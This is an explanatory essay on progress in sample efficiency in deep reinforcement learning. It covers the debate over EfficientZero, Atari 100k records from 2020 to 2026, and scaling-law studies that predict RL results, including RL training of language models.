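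Christiano said these numbers were guesses and suspected that the true gain was above 4, which would make it "at least possibly surprising". Christiano also noted that MuZero had not set the record on this benchmark. If another agent had been better in 2020, more of the progress came in the earlier year and less came from EfficientZero. Christiano then compared the scores game by game and judged progress both substantial and faster than before on about eight games, including Asterix, Breakout and Qbert.

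Christiano's main argument was that progress is smoother when many people work on a problem. They find most of the available improvements soon after these become possible, so a single project rarely leaps ahead. If few people are working on it, an improvement can lie unused for years, and the record jumps when someone picks it up. Since valuable problems attract money and people, Christiano expected large jumps to be rare where much is at stake.

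By this argument, jumps were to be expected on Atari 100k. Learning Atari games in two hours has almost no commercial value, and Christiano estimated that the problem received less than a thousandth of the effort that will go into anything close to transformative AI. The improvement also seemed achievable before EfficientZero, since SPR had shown that predicting future states saves samples and MuZero had shown that planning works on Atari. Combining them mainly required a good implementation of MuZero's search, which is hard to build and which most academic groups lacked.

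Yudkowsky answered that the research leading to the most powerful AI might also come from an area few people worked on. He argued that investors fund what is already profitable, and the decisive method might not be profitable until very late. In that case, a large industry would not prevent a jump, because its researchers would be working on something else. Christiano accepted that the argument depends on this point and predicted that any approach leading to transformative AI would attract far more work than the language models of 2021 before it succeeded.

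Others in the wider debate also pointed out that it is unclear where one field ends and another begins. In 2021, deep reinforcement learning on Atari was fairly crowded, but almost no one was working on tree search on Atari 100k. After any jump, someone can define the field narrowly enough to call it uncrowded. The crowdedness argument is therefore testable only if someone defines the field and counts the people in it beforehand.

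### DeepMind's result and Yudkowsky's concession

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, was puzzled that DeepMind had not already used the consistency loss, because the idea seemed obvious and people had been discussing it since about 2018. A friend at DeepMind told Barnes that researchers there had tried it before they were focused on data efficiency, found that it did not help with large amounts of data, and then ignored it for a while. This account is second-hand, but it fits the observation by Ye and colleagues that some of their changes matter mainly when data are limited.

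Within days of the EfficientZero paper, DeepMind published very similar work, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021). It also added losses on predicted observations or states to MuZero Reanalyze, and one of the three losses tested was SPR's. MuZero alone, trained on 30 million frames per Procgen game, already exceeded the best earlier methods, which had used 200 million, and the added losses improved it further.

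The overlap was not entirely a coincidence, since Ankesh Anand, the first author, had also been one of the two lead authors of SPR and was visiting DeepMind from the University of Montreal. Still, two groups had combined the same ideas at almost the same time, which suggests that someone else would soon have found the combination without Ye and colleagues. Anand and colleagues did not test their agents on Atari 100k, so their work does not confirm the size of EfficientZero's gain.

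Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, was confused that Yudkowsky had begun as if the gain were tenfold or more but had not withdrawn the claim when the estimate dropped to about fourfold. Yudkowsky conceded that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement and, unlike a tenfold gain, did not challenge Christiano's view.

Three weeks later, Christiano argued that events had favored the gradual view. He said that the gain seemed much smaller than Yudkowsky had first thought, that DeepMind had a similar result and had not fallen behind an outside group, and that DeepMind had apparently not cared much about sample efficiency on Atari. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and wrote "you win a Bayes point", meaning that the episode was some evidence for Christiano's view. He blamed his initial mistake partly on the winner's curse, since results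 that attract attention tend to look more impressive than they are.

Yudkowsky's remaining reservation was that most weeks bring nothing dramatic even if progress is jerky. Christiano's view would gain a little support in each of those weeks, while Yudkowsky's would gain a lot once every year or two, so a fair comparison has to cover many cases. Christiano accepted this, and both agreed that the actual gain in sample efficiency was still unknown.

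### How much one case can show

To illustrate the portfolio argument with invented numbers, suppose that 2 percent of record-setting papers bring a tenfold gain in sample efficiency on the gradual view, and 15 percent do on the jerky view. A paper with an ordinary gain is 0.98 / 0.85 = 1.15 times as likely on the gradual view, which is very weak evidence for that view. A paper with a tenfold gain is 0.15 / 0.02 = 7.5 times as likely on the jerky view. It takes about 14 papers with ordinary gains to offset the evidence from one with a tenfold gain.

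The available scores are compatible with both a gain of about fourfold and one above tenfold for EfficientZero. A fourfold gain would be ordinary and should hardly change anyone's mind. A gain above tenfold would be strong evidence for jumps in small fields, though it would not refute Christiano, who expected them there. EfficientZero was also brought into the debate because it looked like a jump, so it can't be used to estimate how common jumps are. That would require choosing cases by a rule, such as taking every new record on a benchmark over several years.

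The case does show that one paper can nearly triple the record score on a small benchmark, and can do so by combining published ideas. A one-year forecast for such a benchmark therefore needs more than a smooth curve through past records. It has to allow for both almost no progress and a large jump.

A jump is also a poor predictor of later progress. The essay *EfficientZero* argued that if one paper could contribute three useful improvements at once, many more must be easy to find, and it predicted that sample efficiency would improve by at least 25 percent within roughly six months and at least 100 percent within two years. A little over a year later, its author graded the first prediction as wrong because EfficientZero still held the record. BBF did not overtake it on mean score until 2023.

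## Results since 2021 as a test of the trend

Dorner fitted the Atari trend to results up to August 2020, so later results can test it. If sample efficiency kept doubling every 10 to 18 months after EfficientZero appeared in November 2021, it should have grown by a factor of between 2^(61/18) ≈ 10 and 2^(61/10) ≈ 69 in the 61 months to December 2026. An agent today should then need roughly 1,500 to 10,000 steps, or 100 seconds to 11 minutes of play, to match the score EfficientZero reached after 100,000 steps.

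The best published scores suggest that agents still need tens of thousands of steps to match EfficientZero's score on 26 games. The trend was more accurate for an easier target, DQN's score on the full suite, at least until 2023. Dorner's rate comes from the full suite and from lower scores, so applying it to EfficientZero's score is already an extrapolation.

### Atari 100k records from 2020 to 2026

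Several groups published new Atari 100k results in 2026. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a world-model agent called Simulus to predict which parts of the image will change, producing an agent called EASimulus. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several Q-networks into one agent. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) introduces MeanQ-BBF, a similar ensemble of five copies of BBF.

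| Agent | Date | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | July 2020 | 0.704 | 0.415 | 0.337* |
| EfficientZero | November 2021 | 1.943 | 1.090 | 1.020* |
| DreamerV3 | January 2023 | 1.150* | 0.575* | 0.521* |
| BBF | May 2023 | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 |
| EfficientZero V2 | March 2024 | 2.428 | 1.286 | about 1.3* |
| DIAMOND | May 2024 | 1.459* | 0.373* | 0.641* |
| Simulus | February 2025 | 1.609* | 0.737* | 0.913* |
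| EASimulus | January 2026 | 1.818 | 0.773 | 1.004 |
| Agent of Chen and colleagues | August 2026 | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 |
| MeanQ-BBF | November 2026 | – | – | 0.96 |

*These figures do not come from the paper that introduced the agent. The IQMs of SPR and EfficientZero are from Schwarzer and colleagues, and the scores of DreamerV3, DIAMOND and Simulus are from Peng and colleagues. The IQM of EfficientZero V2 is an estimate from its average score in each game. The same method gives 1.05 for EfficientZero, so the estimate is probably slightly high.

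Later papers often report different scores for the same older agent. DreamerV3's median, for example, is 0.575 in the table above, 0.490 in *EfficientZero V2* and 0.466 in the paper by Chen and colleagues. Even the paper that introduces an agent can be inconsistent. The game scores in *EfficientZero V2* give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23 for its own agent, but the paper reports 2.428 and 1.286.

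In 2023, BBF set new records for the mean and IQM, but not the median. EfficientZero V2 set new records for all three measures in March 2024. No later agent in the table beats it on any of these measures, so its records have stood for 33 months.

Some of the 2026 papers still present their agents as the best because they compare them with fewer other agents. Peng and colleagues leave out agents that use lookahead search and describe EASimulus as the first world-model agent with a superhuman IQM, but EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model, had reached an IQM of 1.020 more than four years earlier. Chen and colleagues report the highest median in their comparison, but they leave out EfficientZero and EfficientZero V2, which both have higher medians.

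The IQM tripled in the 16 months between SPR and EfficientZero. In the five years since, it has risen by only about a quarter.

### How BBF uses a larger network

BBF is a modified version of SR-SPR, which adds periodic resets to SPR. BBF does not use planning, and it replaces the usual three-layer network with a 15-layer one whose layers are four times their standard width.

A larger network alone does not help. SR-SPR's scores collapse as its network grows, probably because it overfits. A network that trains many times on a small amount of early experience fits it too closely and then has trouble learning from new experience. The high replay ratio of 8 makes this worse.

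BBF counters this with resets. Every 40,000 updates, it replaces the last layers of the network with random ones and moves the weights of the earlier layers halfway towards random values. The agent keeps its replay buffer, so it can quickly relearn from everything it has experienced. A full run makes 800,000 updates, which allows for about 20 resets.

BBF also changes its training targets after each reset. At first it adds up ten steps of real rewards, which spreads information about rewards quickly but makes the final estimates less accurate. Over the next 10,000 updates, it reduces the ten steps to three and gives distant rewards more weight by raising the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997.

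BBF keeps SPR's prediction task, and removing it lowers the score substantially. EfficientZero, another record-holder, is a very different method but depends on nearly the same component.

BBF improved compute efficiency more than sample efficiency. Schwarzer and colleagues report that it performs about as well as EfficientZero with at most a quarter of the GPU-hours. A fourfold gain in 18 months is a doubling time of 9 months, although this is a single comparison in GPU-hours. Part of the saving came from removing the adjustable noise that SPR added to its weights to encourage exploration. The noise multiplied the operations per pass through the network by 2.5, and removing it had no significant effect on BBF's scores.

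### What EfficientZero V2 changed

EfficientZero V2 keeps its predecessor's learned model and consistency loss but changes the search. It draws a limited set of candidate actions, then repeatedly divides simulations among the remaining candidates and drops the weaker half until one is left. This requires fewer simulations than EfficientZero's search and also works for continuous control, where an agent cannot list every possible action.

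The second change concerns stale value targets, which EfficientZero corrected only partly. For old data, V2 uses no stored rewards at all, only an average over the N simulations of a new search:

value = (1/N) · Σ (discounted predicted rewards along the path + discounted value of its last state).

The rewards now come from the current policy, but they are only as accurate as the learned model. V2 therefore uses the stored rewards early in training, when the model is still poor, and for recent data, because the policy has hardly changed since it was collected. The new targets require no extra computation, because the agent already runs the same search to get its policy targets.

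V2 outperformed DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks across Atari and continuous control. Its lead shrank when all the agents had more data, so part of its advantage is specific to training with little data.

### The 2026 re-run of BBF

Feigenbaum and colleagues re-ran BBF and got an IQM of 0.84, compared with the published 1.045. To save computation, they used a replay ratio of 2 instead of 8 and five runs per game instead of 50, so their lower score does not show that the original was wrong.

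The ensemble averages the Q-values of its five networks, both to choose actions and to calculate training targets. Averaging reduces random error, which in turn reduces the overestimation of Q-values. The ensemble reached an IQM of 0.96 and beat BBF on 15 of the 26 games. A single BBF network of about the same total size scored 0.72, which again shows that size alone does not help.

The ensemble took about eight times as much GPU time as BBF, partly because training each of its five networks requires estimates from all five. The original BBF scored 1.045 with a replay ratio of 8, which takes only four times as many updates as a ratio of 2. More replay looks like a better use of computation than an ensemble, although the two results come from different studies.

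### Steps needed to match EfficientZero

BBF barely improved on the overall record. Its IQM after 100,000 steps was only 0.025 higher than EfficientZero's, so it needed almost as many steps to reach the same score. Extrapolating the trend would have given a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction over those 18 months. BBF was a large advance, however, among agents that do not plan or use a world model. It reached human level with a fifth as many samples as SR-SPR and at most a sixteenth as many as DQN or Rainbow.

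The number of steps EfficientZero V2 needs to match EfficientZero has to be estimated from V2's final score. Its IQM is about 1.24 times EfficientZero's when both are calculated from average game scores. V2 would need about 80,000 steps if scores rise in proportion to experience, and about 50,000 if they rise as slowly as those of Kielak's overtrained Rainbow did after 100,000 steps.

Since no later agent in the table has a higher score, these estimates imply a gain of 1.24- to 2-fold in 61 months, or a doubling time of 5 to 16 years. The trend could have continued only if the estimates are badly wrong. V2 could match EfficientZero after 10,000 steps only if its score rose by just 7 percent with each further doubling of experience.

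### DQN's score on the full suite

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF on 55 Atari games with sticky actions. After 100,000 steps, it roughly matched the final score of DQN, which had trained on 500 times as much data. A 500-fold gain from February 2015 to May 2023 corresponds to a doubling time of 11 months.

The true gain may be smaller. The paper also describes BBF as matching DQN's performance after 256 hours of play, but DQN's full run lasts 926 hours. If DQN had already reached that score after 256 hours, the gain is 128-fold and the doubling time is 14 months. Both doubling times are within Dorner's range of 10 to 18 months, even though BBF came almost three years after Dorner's data end. The match is only approximate, because Dorner used the median without sticky actions and BBF's comparison uses the IQM with them.

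If this trend has continued since May 2023, agents should now need 5,000 to 19,000 steps to reach DQN's score. The later Atari 100k results cover only 26 games, so they cannot test this prediction.

Progress towards Rainbow's higher score has been slower. With a replay ratio of 2, BBF needed 1 million steps to match the score Rainbow reached after 20 million, which gives a doubling time of about 15 months. But the agent in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) needed 20 million frames to match Rainbow's score after 200 million. The method separates the effect of the agent's actions on the reward from that of chance, so the agent can learn from long stretches of old play.

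A tenfold gain since October 2017 means a doubling about every two and a half years, whereas Dorner's slowest rate would have produced about a 50-fold gain over the same period. The actual gain is somewhat larger than tenfold, because Pan and Schölkopf's agents with wider networks did better after the same number of frames. But DreamerV3, which is three years older, performed about as well as one of these agents.

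Another comparison puts DreamerV3 ahead of a newer agent. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) introduced an agent with an IQM of 0.90 after 10 million frames. DreamerV3 scored 1.46 and Rainbow 0.61.

### Two tasks in DeepMind Control

Learning to control a body from images had the fastest trends in Dorner's data, with doubling times of 4 to 9 months. The table gives scores on two such tasks from *EfficientZero V2* (200,000 steps) and Peng and colleagues (500,000 steps). In Hopper Hop, a one-legged body has to hop forwards, and in Cheetah Run, a two-legged body has to run. The agent DrQ-v2 has no world model, and EADream is DreamerV3 with the same addition as EASimulus.

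| Agent | Date | Steps | Hopper Hop | Cheetah Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | July 2021 | 200,000 | 26 | 418 |
| DrQ-v2 | July 2021 | 500,000 | 190 | 691 |
| DreamerV3 | January 2023 | 200,000 | 76 | 587 |
| DreamerV3 | January 2023 | 500,000 | 370 | 729 |
| EfficientZero V2 | March 2024 | 200,000 | 206 | 632 |
| EADream | January 2026 | 500,000 | 312 | 874 |

In Hopper Hop, EfficientZero V2 passed DrQ-v2's later score of 190 within 200,000 steps, so it needed at least 2.5 times fewer steps than DrQ-v2. It finished only slightly above that score, so it probably passed it late in the run, and the true gain is unlikely to be much more than 2.5-fold. After 200,000 steps in Cheetah Run, EfficientZero V2 was still below DrQ-v2's later score of 691, so the gain there was less than 2.5-fold.

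A 2.5-fold gain over these 32 months corresponds to a doubling time of two years. At Dorner's rates, the gain would have been at least 12-fold for learning from images in general, and 11-fold at the slowest rate for Cheetah Run. Results from three training runs per task are noisy, but only very large noise could explain a gap of this size. As on Walker Walk, the trend broke down well before reaching any obvious physical limit.

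### Why gains on Atari 100k became smaller

One possible explanation is saturation, meaning that the benchmark leaves little room to improve. Agents have passed human level on average, but they still fall short on some games. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from human level, with a game at or above that level counted as zero. The gap was 0.577 for SPR, 0.371 for EfficientZero and 0.344 for BBF. EfficientZero V2's game scores give about the same gap as BBF's.

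Agents therefore still have much room to improve, but recent ones have mostly improved on games where they were already superhuman. About half of the rise in the mean from EfficientZero to EfficientZero V2 comes from Asterix and Demon Attack. V2's average score is still below the human tester's on 11 of the 26 games.

Some of these 11 games have rewards that are hard to find. EfficientZero V2 scored only 100 points in Private Eye, where BBF barely beat random play, and nothing in Freeway, where a player scores only by crossing a busy road. More replay and better planning help little if the agent has never encountered the reward. But hard exploration cannot explain the whole slowdown, because Pan and Schölkopf excluded games such as Montezuma's Revenge because their rewards are hard to find, and still found only a modest gain over Rainbow.

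Researchers may also have turned to other goals. Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, focused on Crafter, a survival game in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. Their agent was the first to outscore human experts at Crafter within 10 million steps, and they used Atari 100k only as an additional check. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NASDAQ*, tested one method on 87 environments from four benchmarks and emphasized shorter training times. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) returned to runs of 200 million frames on a set of difficult Atari games.

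This shift probably slowed improvement in the record, since an agent built for many tasks or for fast training is not tuned for two hours of Atari play. But at least four papers from 2026 still report results on the benchmark, and both Chen and colleagues and Feigenbaum and colleagues designed their ensembles for small amounts of data. Lack of attention alone therefore does not convincingly explain the slowdown.

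### Reasoning models that learn new games

Agents trained from scratch also have to learn things that people already know, such as that a key may open a door. Pretrained models have much of this knowledge, and in some games they now need far less new experience than deep reinforcement learning agents.

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with eight large reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act. Both played games on small grids, with tasks such as finding a key, catching birds or guiding creatures to safety. Objects appeared only as colors, so players had to work out the rules by trying things. Each game had nine levels, and later levels introduced new rules.

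The reasoning models were not trained on the games. They received each position as text and kept their earlier moves and reasoning in context. Botos and colleagues also trained EfficientZero V2 and Double DQN on the games, testing 256 combinations of settings per game for each agent. EfficientZero V2 first trained on three easier levels of each game.

They then counted the steps each player needed for a first win on a level and compared the distributions on a logarithmic scale, where a distance of 0 means a perfect match with the human players. The closest reasoning model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, had a distance of 0.28, and the furthest had 0.65. Double DQN, at 3.07, and EfficientZero V2, at 3.22 including its practice levels, both needed orders of magnitude more experience than people.

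The reasoning models fell short of people in some respects. Human players solved 75 percent of the levels, while the best reasoning model solved 65 percent, the smallest 11 percent, and Double DQN 28 percent. After a first win, people typically needed 32 steps to win the same level again, EfficientZero V2 needed 40, and the reasoning models needed 45 to 88. Some reasoning models repeated their first winning route even after they had described a shorter one. EfficientZero V2 could play a level efficiently once it had learned it, so its main weakness was in the learning.

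The comparison counts only steps in the new games, not the text and computation used in pretraining, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of that text described similar games. The main results also come from prompts that explained how grid games generally work and gave hints for discovering rules. The input format is a less likely explanation for the gap, because the deep reinforcement learning agents also received the type and position of each object and did not have to interpret images.

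These results therefore do not extend the trend for agents trained from scratch, but they matter for forecasts of how much new experience the best available system will need. On games like these, switching to a pretrained model saved far more experience than five years of progress on Atari 100k did. Botos and colleagues did not test the models on Atari, where an agent must react to moving images about 15 times a second, so the saving there could be much smaller.

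## Scaling experiments: predicting one method from smaller runs

The agents that set the records differ in algorithm, network, settings and hardware, so a trend through their results mixes many kinds of progress. In a scaling experiment, researchers keep the algorithm fixed, run it several times at small scale, fit a formula to the results, and use the formula to predict a larger run. They can then carry out the larger run and measure the prediction's error.

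Researchers have long used such formulas to guide the pretraining of language models. They applied them later to reinforcement learning, where the agent collects its own data, so any change in training also changes that data.

### How more replay saves experience

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied algorithms that, like DQN, learn Q-values and reuse stored experience. Many researchers considered these algorithms too erratic for prediction. The study's main variable is the replay ratio, written σ. For a given algorithm, network and target score, the number of environment steps an agent needs is approximately

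D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α.

D_min is the number of steps the agent would need even with unlimited replay, and α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. The second term shrinks as σ grows, because more updates extract more from each step. The computation needed to reach the same score is

C(σ) = 10 · N · B(σ) · σ · D(σ),

where N is the number of weights in the network, B is the batch size (the number of transitions in each update), and σ · D is the number of updates. The factor of 10 counts operations per weight and transition. Each update takes three forward passes through the network, at two operations each, and one backward pass, at four.

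Raising the replay ratio σ without changing other settings can make an agent worse, as Fedus and colleagues found with Rainbow. To prevent this, Rybkin and colleagues use smaller batches, which reduce overfitting, and a lower learning rate, which keeps the network able to fit new targets later in training. The best value of each setting falls as a power of σ. On the standard OpenAI Gym tasks, which include the MuJoCo bodies, the best batch size B is proportional to σ^−0.33, so an eightfold increase in the replay ratio halves it.

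These rules are only approximate. On DeepMind Control, the best batch size has a correlation of −0.40 with the replay ratio, and the best learning rate has a correlation of −0.46. But agents that followed the rules still needed less data than agents that kept settings tuned for a single replay ratio, and the advantage grew at higher ratios.

### A worked exchange on HalfCheetah

For Soft Actor-Critic on the OpenAI Gym tasks, the fitted formula is

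D(σ) = D_min · (1 + (σ/4.02)^−0.69),

with a D_min of 78,000 steps for HalfCheetah. Together with the rule for batch size, it gives the following exchange:

| Replay ratio | Steps to reach the target | Computation, relative to a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 407,000 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 282,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 204,000 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 156,000 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 127,000 | 1.81 |
| 16 | 108,000 | 2.46 |

The two columns form a Pareto frontier when plotted against each other, so an agent can use less of one resource only by using more of the other. Raising the ratio from 1 to 8 saves about 155,000 steps, a 2.2-fold reduction, but takes 1.8 times as much computation. Kielak's overtrained Rainbow made a similar trade-off on Atari.

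Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much a saved step is worth. The network has about 150,000 weights, so the computation rises from 1.8 × 10¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about 900 million extra operations for each step saved. Rybkin and colleagues count a step on these tasks as equivalent to 5 billion operations, to reflect the time it takes. By that measure, a ratio of 8 is clearly better than a ratio of 1. On a physical robot, where saving a step is worth much more computation, an even higher ratio would be better.

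Doubling the ratio saves a smaller share of steps as the ratio rises. Going from 0.5 to 1 reduces the steps by 31 percent for 10 percent more computation, while going from 8 to 16 reduces them by 15 percent for 36 percent more. Even unlimited replay would require at least 78,000 steps, 3.6 times fewer than a ratio of 1. At Dorner's average doubling time of 11 months for state-based control, a 3.6-fold gain equals 20 months of progress. More replay alone therefore could not have sustained that trend for five years, so other improvements must have lowered D_min.

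The remaining gain is even smaller for BRO, a newer algorithm with a larger network. The formula fitted to its DeepMind Control results allows at most a 1.6-fold reduction, starting from a ratio of 1.

### Accuracy of the predictions

Rybkin and colleagues fitted their formulas to 12 tasks. They ran Soft Actor-Critic on four tasks from OpenAI Gym, BRO on seven from DeepMind Control, and PQL on one robot-arm task in the simulator IsaacGym. PQL collects experience from many simulations in parallel, and its replay ratios were between 1/65,536 and 1/1,024.

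Rybkin and colleagues tested extrapolation on OpenAI Gym by leaving out the two replay ratios that needed the most computation, fitting the formula to the rest, and predicting the missing results. They then did the same with the two ratios that needed the most data. They report errors of 7.8 percent when extrapolating towards more computation and 10.6 percent when extrapolating towards more data. An error of 10.6 percent is about a seventh of a doubling, or less than two months of progress at a rate of one doubling every 11 months.

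This is far more accurate than any forecast from the published records could be, but the extrapolation is also much shorter. Each replay ratio is double the one before, and the ones left out are within a factor of 4 of the fitted range. According to the formula, a change of that size alters the computation and the data by at most about a factor of 2 each.

A further test concerned higher scores. Rybkin and colleagues do not extrapolate the scores themselves, because scores can rise unevenly. They instead define a budget,

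F = C + δ · D,

where δ is the price of one step in operations, and fit the best replay ratio as a power of F. They left out the two largest budgets, and the ratios predicted for these from the smaller ones worked well. The study did not vary the size of the network or test much larger models, so it is unclear whether the formulas hold over several orders of magnitude.

### Dividing computation between replay and network size

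Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added the size of the network to the formula:

D(σ, N) = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β.

More replay shrinks the middle term and a larger network shrinks the last one, both with diminishing returns. Putting all the extra computation into either replay or network size leaves the other term as large as before. In the experiments, raising only the replay ratio required 26 percent more data on average than the best division of the same computation between the two, and enlarging only the network required 11 percent more.

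Finding this division took a large grid of runs with BRO and SimbaV2, a similar algorithm. Layer widths ranged from 256 to 4,096 units, replay ratios from 1 to 8, and batch sizes from 4 to 4,096. The best batch size was larger for large networks than for small ones.

Fu and colleagues call the underlying problem TD-overfitting, after temporal-difference learning, which DQN and its descendants use to calculate their targets. A small network cannot keep different situations apart, so an update that corrects one Q-value distorts others. The same network produces the next targets, so they are distorted too. A large batch makes each update more precise, but when the targets are poor, more precise updates move the network further in the wrong direction. The error then decreases on the training data but increases on held-out transitions.

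To check that the targets were to blame, they trained a second network to fit the main network's targets without influencing the agent's behavior. When the main network was small, even a large second network did poorly on the held-back transitions. But even a small second network fitted the targets fairly well when the main network was large.

Averaged over four tasks, the formula's error was 10.0 percent for the combinations used in the fit, 14.9 percent for new combinations between them, and 18.0 percent for combinations outside the fitted range. An 18 percent error is about a quarter of a doubling. The rule for the best batch size had a much larger error, 48.9 percent, but this did little harm because batches two to four times larger than the predicted size needed only 18 percent more data.

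The two studies count computation differently. Fu and colleagues leave out the batch size, because the transitions in a batch can be processed in parallel. By their count, the exchange on HalfCheetah would take 3.6 times as much computation instead of 1.8. A higher replay ratio also makes training longer, because updates have to follow one another, while much of the work of a larger network can run in parallel. A forecast of compute efficiency therefore has to specify whether it covers computation or training time, and how it counts computation.

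### World models of Atari games

In Fu and colleagues' formula, a larger network always reduces the data needed. BBF showed that on Atari, whether it does can depend on the training method, and *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) found that for world models it also depends on the game.

Kim trained a separate transformer world model for each of the 26 games in Atari 100k. The models had between 2 and 96 layers, or about 6 million to 300 million weights, and Kim averaged eight runs of each. All learned from the same 100,000 steps of recorded play. Kim measured each model's error in predicting play it had not trained on.

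| Effect of making the model larger | Games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models are better | 12 | Assault, Asterix, Demon Attack |
| Larger models are worse | 6 | Alien, Amidar, Breakout |
| Larger models are worse at first, then better | 2 | Pong, Qbert |
| Size makes little difference | 6 | Freeway, Frostbite, Seaquest |

In Pong, the error fell from 2 to 8 layers, rose between 12 and 48, and was lowest at 96. A curve fitted only to the smallest models, or only to the middle sizes, would have predicted the wrong trend for larger ones. The average over all games improved with size up to 48 layers, even though larger models did worse in some games.

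Kim attributes the pattern to double descent, an effect also seen in other kinds of machine learning. A network just large enough to reproduce its training data also reproduces the noise in it, while a much larger one can find a smoother solution. If Kim is right, even 96 layers are too few to reach this second phase in games such as Amidar. That is doubtful, because four layers already brought the training error in Amidar close to zero, which usually marks the start of that phase. The measured differences between games hold whether or not the explanation is correct.

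Kim then trained a single model on all 26 games, with up to 1.2 billion weights. Once this model was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger did not worsen its results in any game. Joint training provides 26 times as much data in total, which might explain this stability, but a preliminary test with a fixed training budget showed the same effect. At the same size, the joint model was still less accurate than separate models in the four games Kim compares directly.

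The size of the world model also affected how well the policies played. Kim trained policies entirely inside the world models and then tested them in the real games. In Amidar and Qbert, policies trained in a 12-layer model did better than those trained in larger ones, but in Demon Attack, a 48-layer model produced better policies than a 24-layer one.

These results differ from ordinary Atari 100k results because the recorded play came from expert agents that had trained for up to about 100 million steps per game. Random moves were mixed in, making up nearly all moves at the start of the recording, few at the end, and about 9 percent overall. The policies reached a median of 77 percent of the experts' scores, on a scale where random play is 0. An agent that starts from scratch would have to find the later stages of each game itself, and Kim's experiment does not show how model size affects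 that.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

The largest reinforcement learning runs now train language models. Because these models are pretrained, their results can't be used to extend the trends for agents trained from scratch. But companies use far more computation for these runs, so predicting a long run from a short one is more valuable.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study such predictions in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), mostly with a model of 8 billion weights that solves math problems. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and a program checks the final result of each. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average reward is −0.5, so each correct answer is 1.5 above average and each wrong one is 0.5 below. Training makes the tokens (words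 or parts of words) in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these differences.

Every 100 updates, the model attempts 1,000 problems kept out of training. Khatri and colleagues fit its pass rate R, the share of correct answers, with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the computation used so far, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point, so B and C_mid describe efficiency.

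The best combination of methods they found is called ScaleRL. The table gives the fitted values for its standard version and three variants.

| Version of ScaleRL | C_mid, GPU-hours | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Allowing longer answers makes training less efficient at first but raises the pass rate that training eventually approaches. If the model starts with a pass rate of 30 percent, the fitted curves give 54 percent after 5,000 GPU-hours for the standard version and 36 percent for the version with longer answers. The curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours, and by 100,000 the version with longer answers leads by 64 percent to 61. As on Atari, the ranking of two methods can depend on the compute budget, but here one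 can predict the reversal from the fitted curves.

The larger model passed the smaller one's final performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Much of the apparent progress in this kind of training may therefore come from better or larger starting models.

### Predicting a run of 100,000 GPU-hours

For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results closely followed the prediction. The early fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. Three repeated runs of the standard version had ceilings within 0.015 of their average, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

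This was an easier test than the length of the run suggests. According to the fitted curve, the model had achieved 93 percent of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent after 100,000. The pass rate therefore rose by at most 3 percentage points in the second half, so a forecast of no change would also have been within 3 points. The larger model's run was a somewhat harder test. The fit used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict results up to 45,000, and the pass rate rose by up to 6 points over that range.

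The choice of formula matters more than the test shows. Scaling studies of pretraining usually use a power law, here

R(C) = A − D/C^B,

where D is a constant. Fitted to the same results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect pass rate. When Khatri and colleagues left out the results before 5,000 GPU-hours, its ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the sigmoid still gave 0.645. The two formulas become nearly identical at high computation, so they differ mainly in how they treat the early part of training.

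*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid with a simpler rule, where the pass rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of computation. Both fitted the observed results almost perfectly. Extrapolating to about twice the computation was reliable for math problems and average scores, but less so for coding and planning. Typical runs often end long before the sigmoid nears its ceiling, so the data may not be enough to determine which formula is right.

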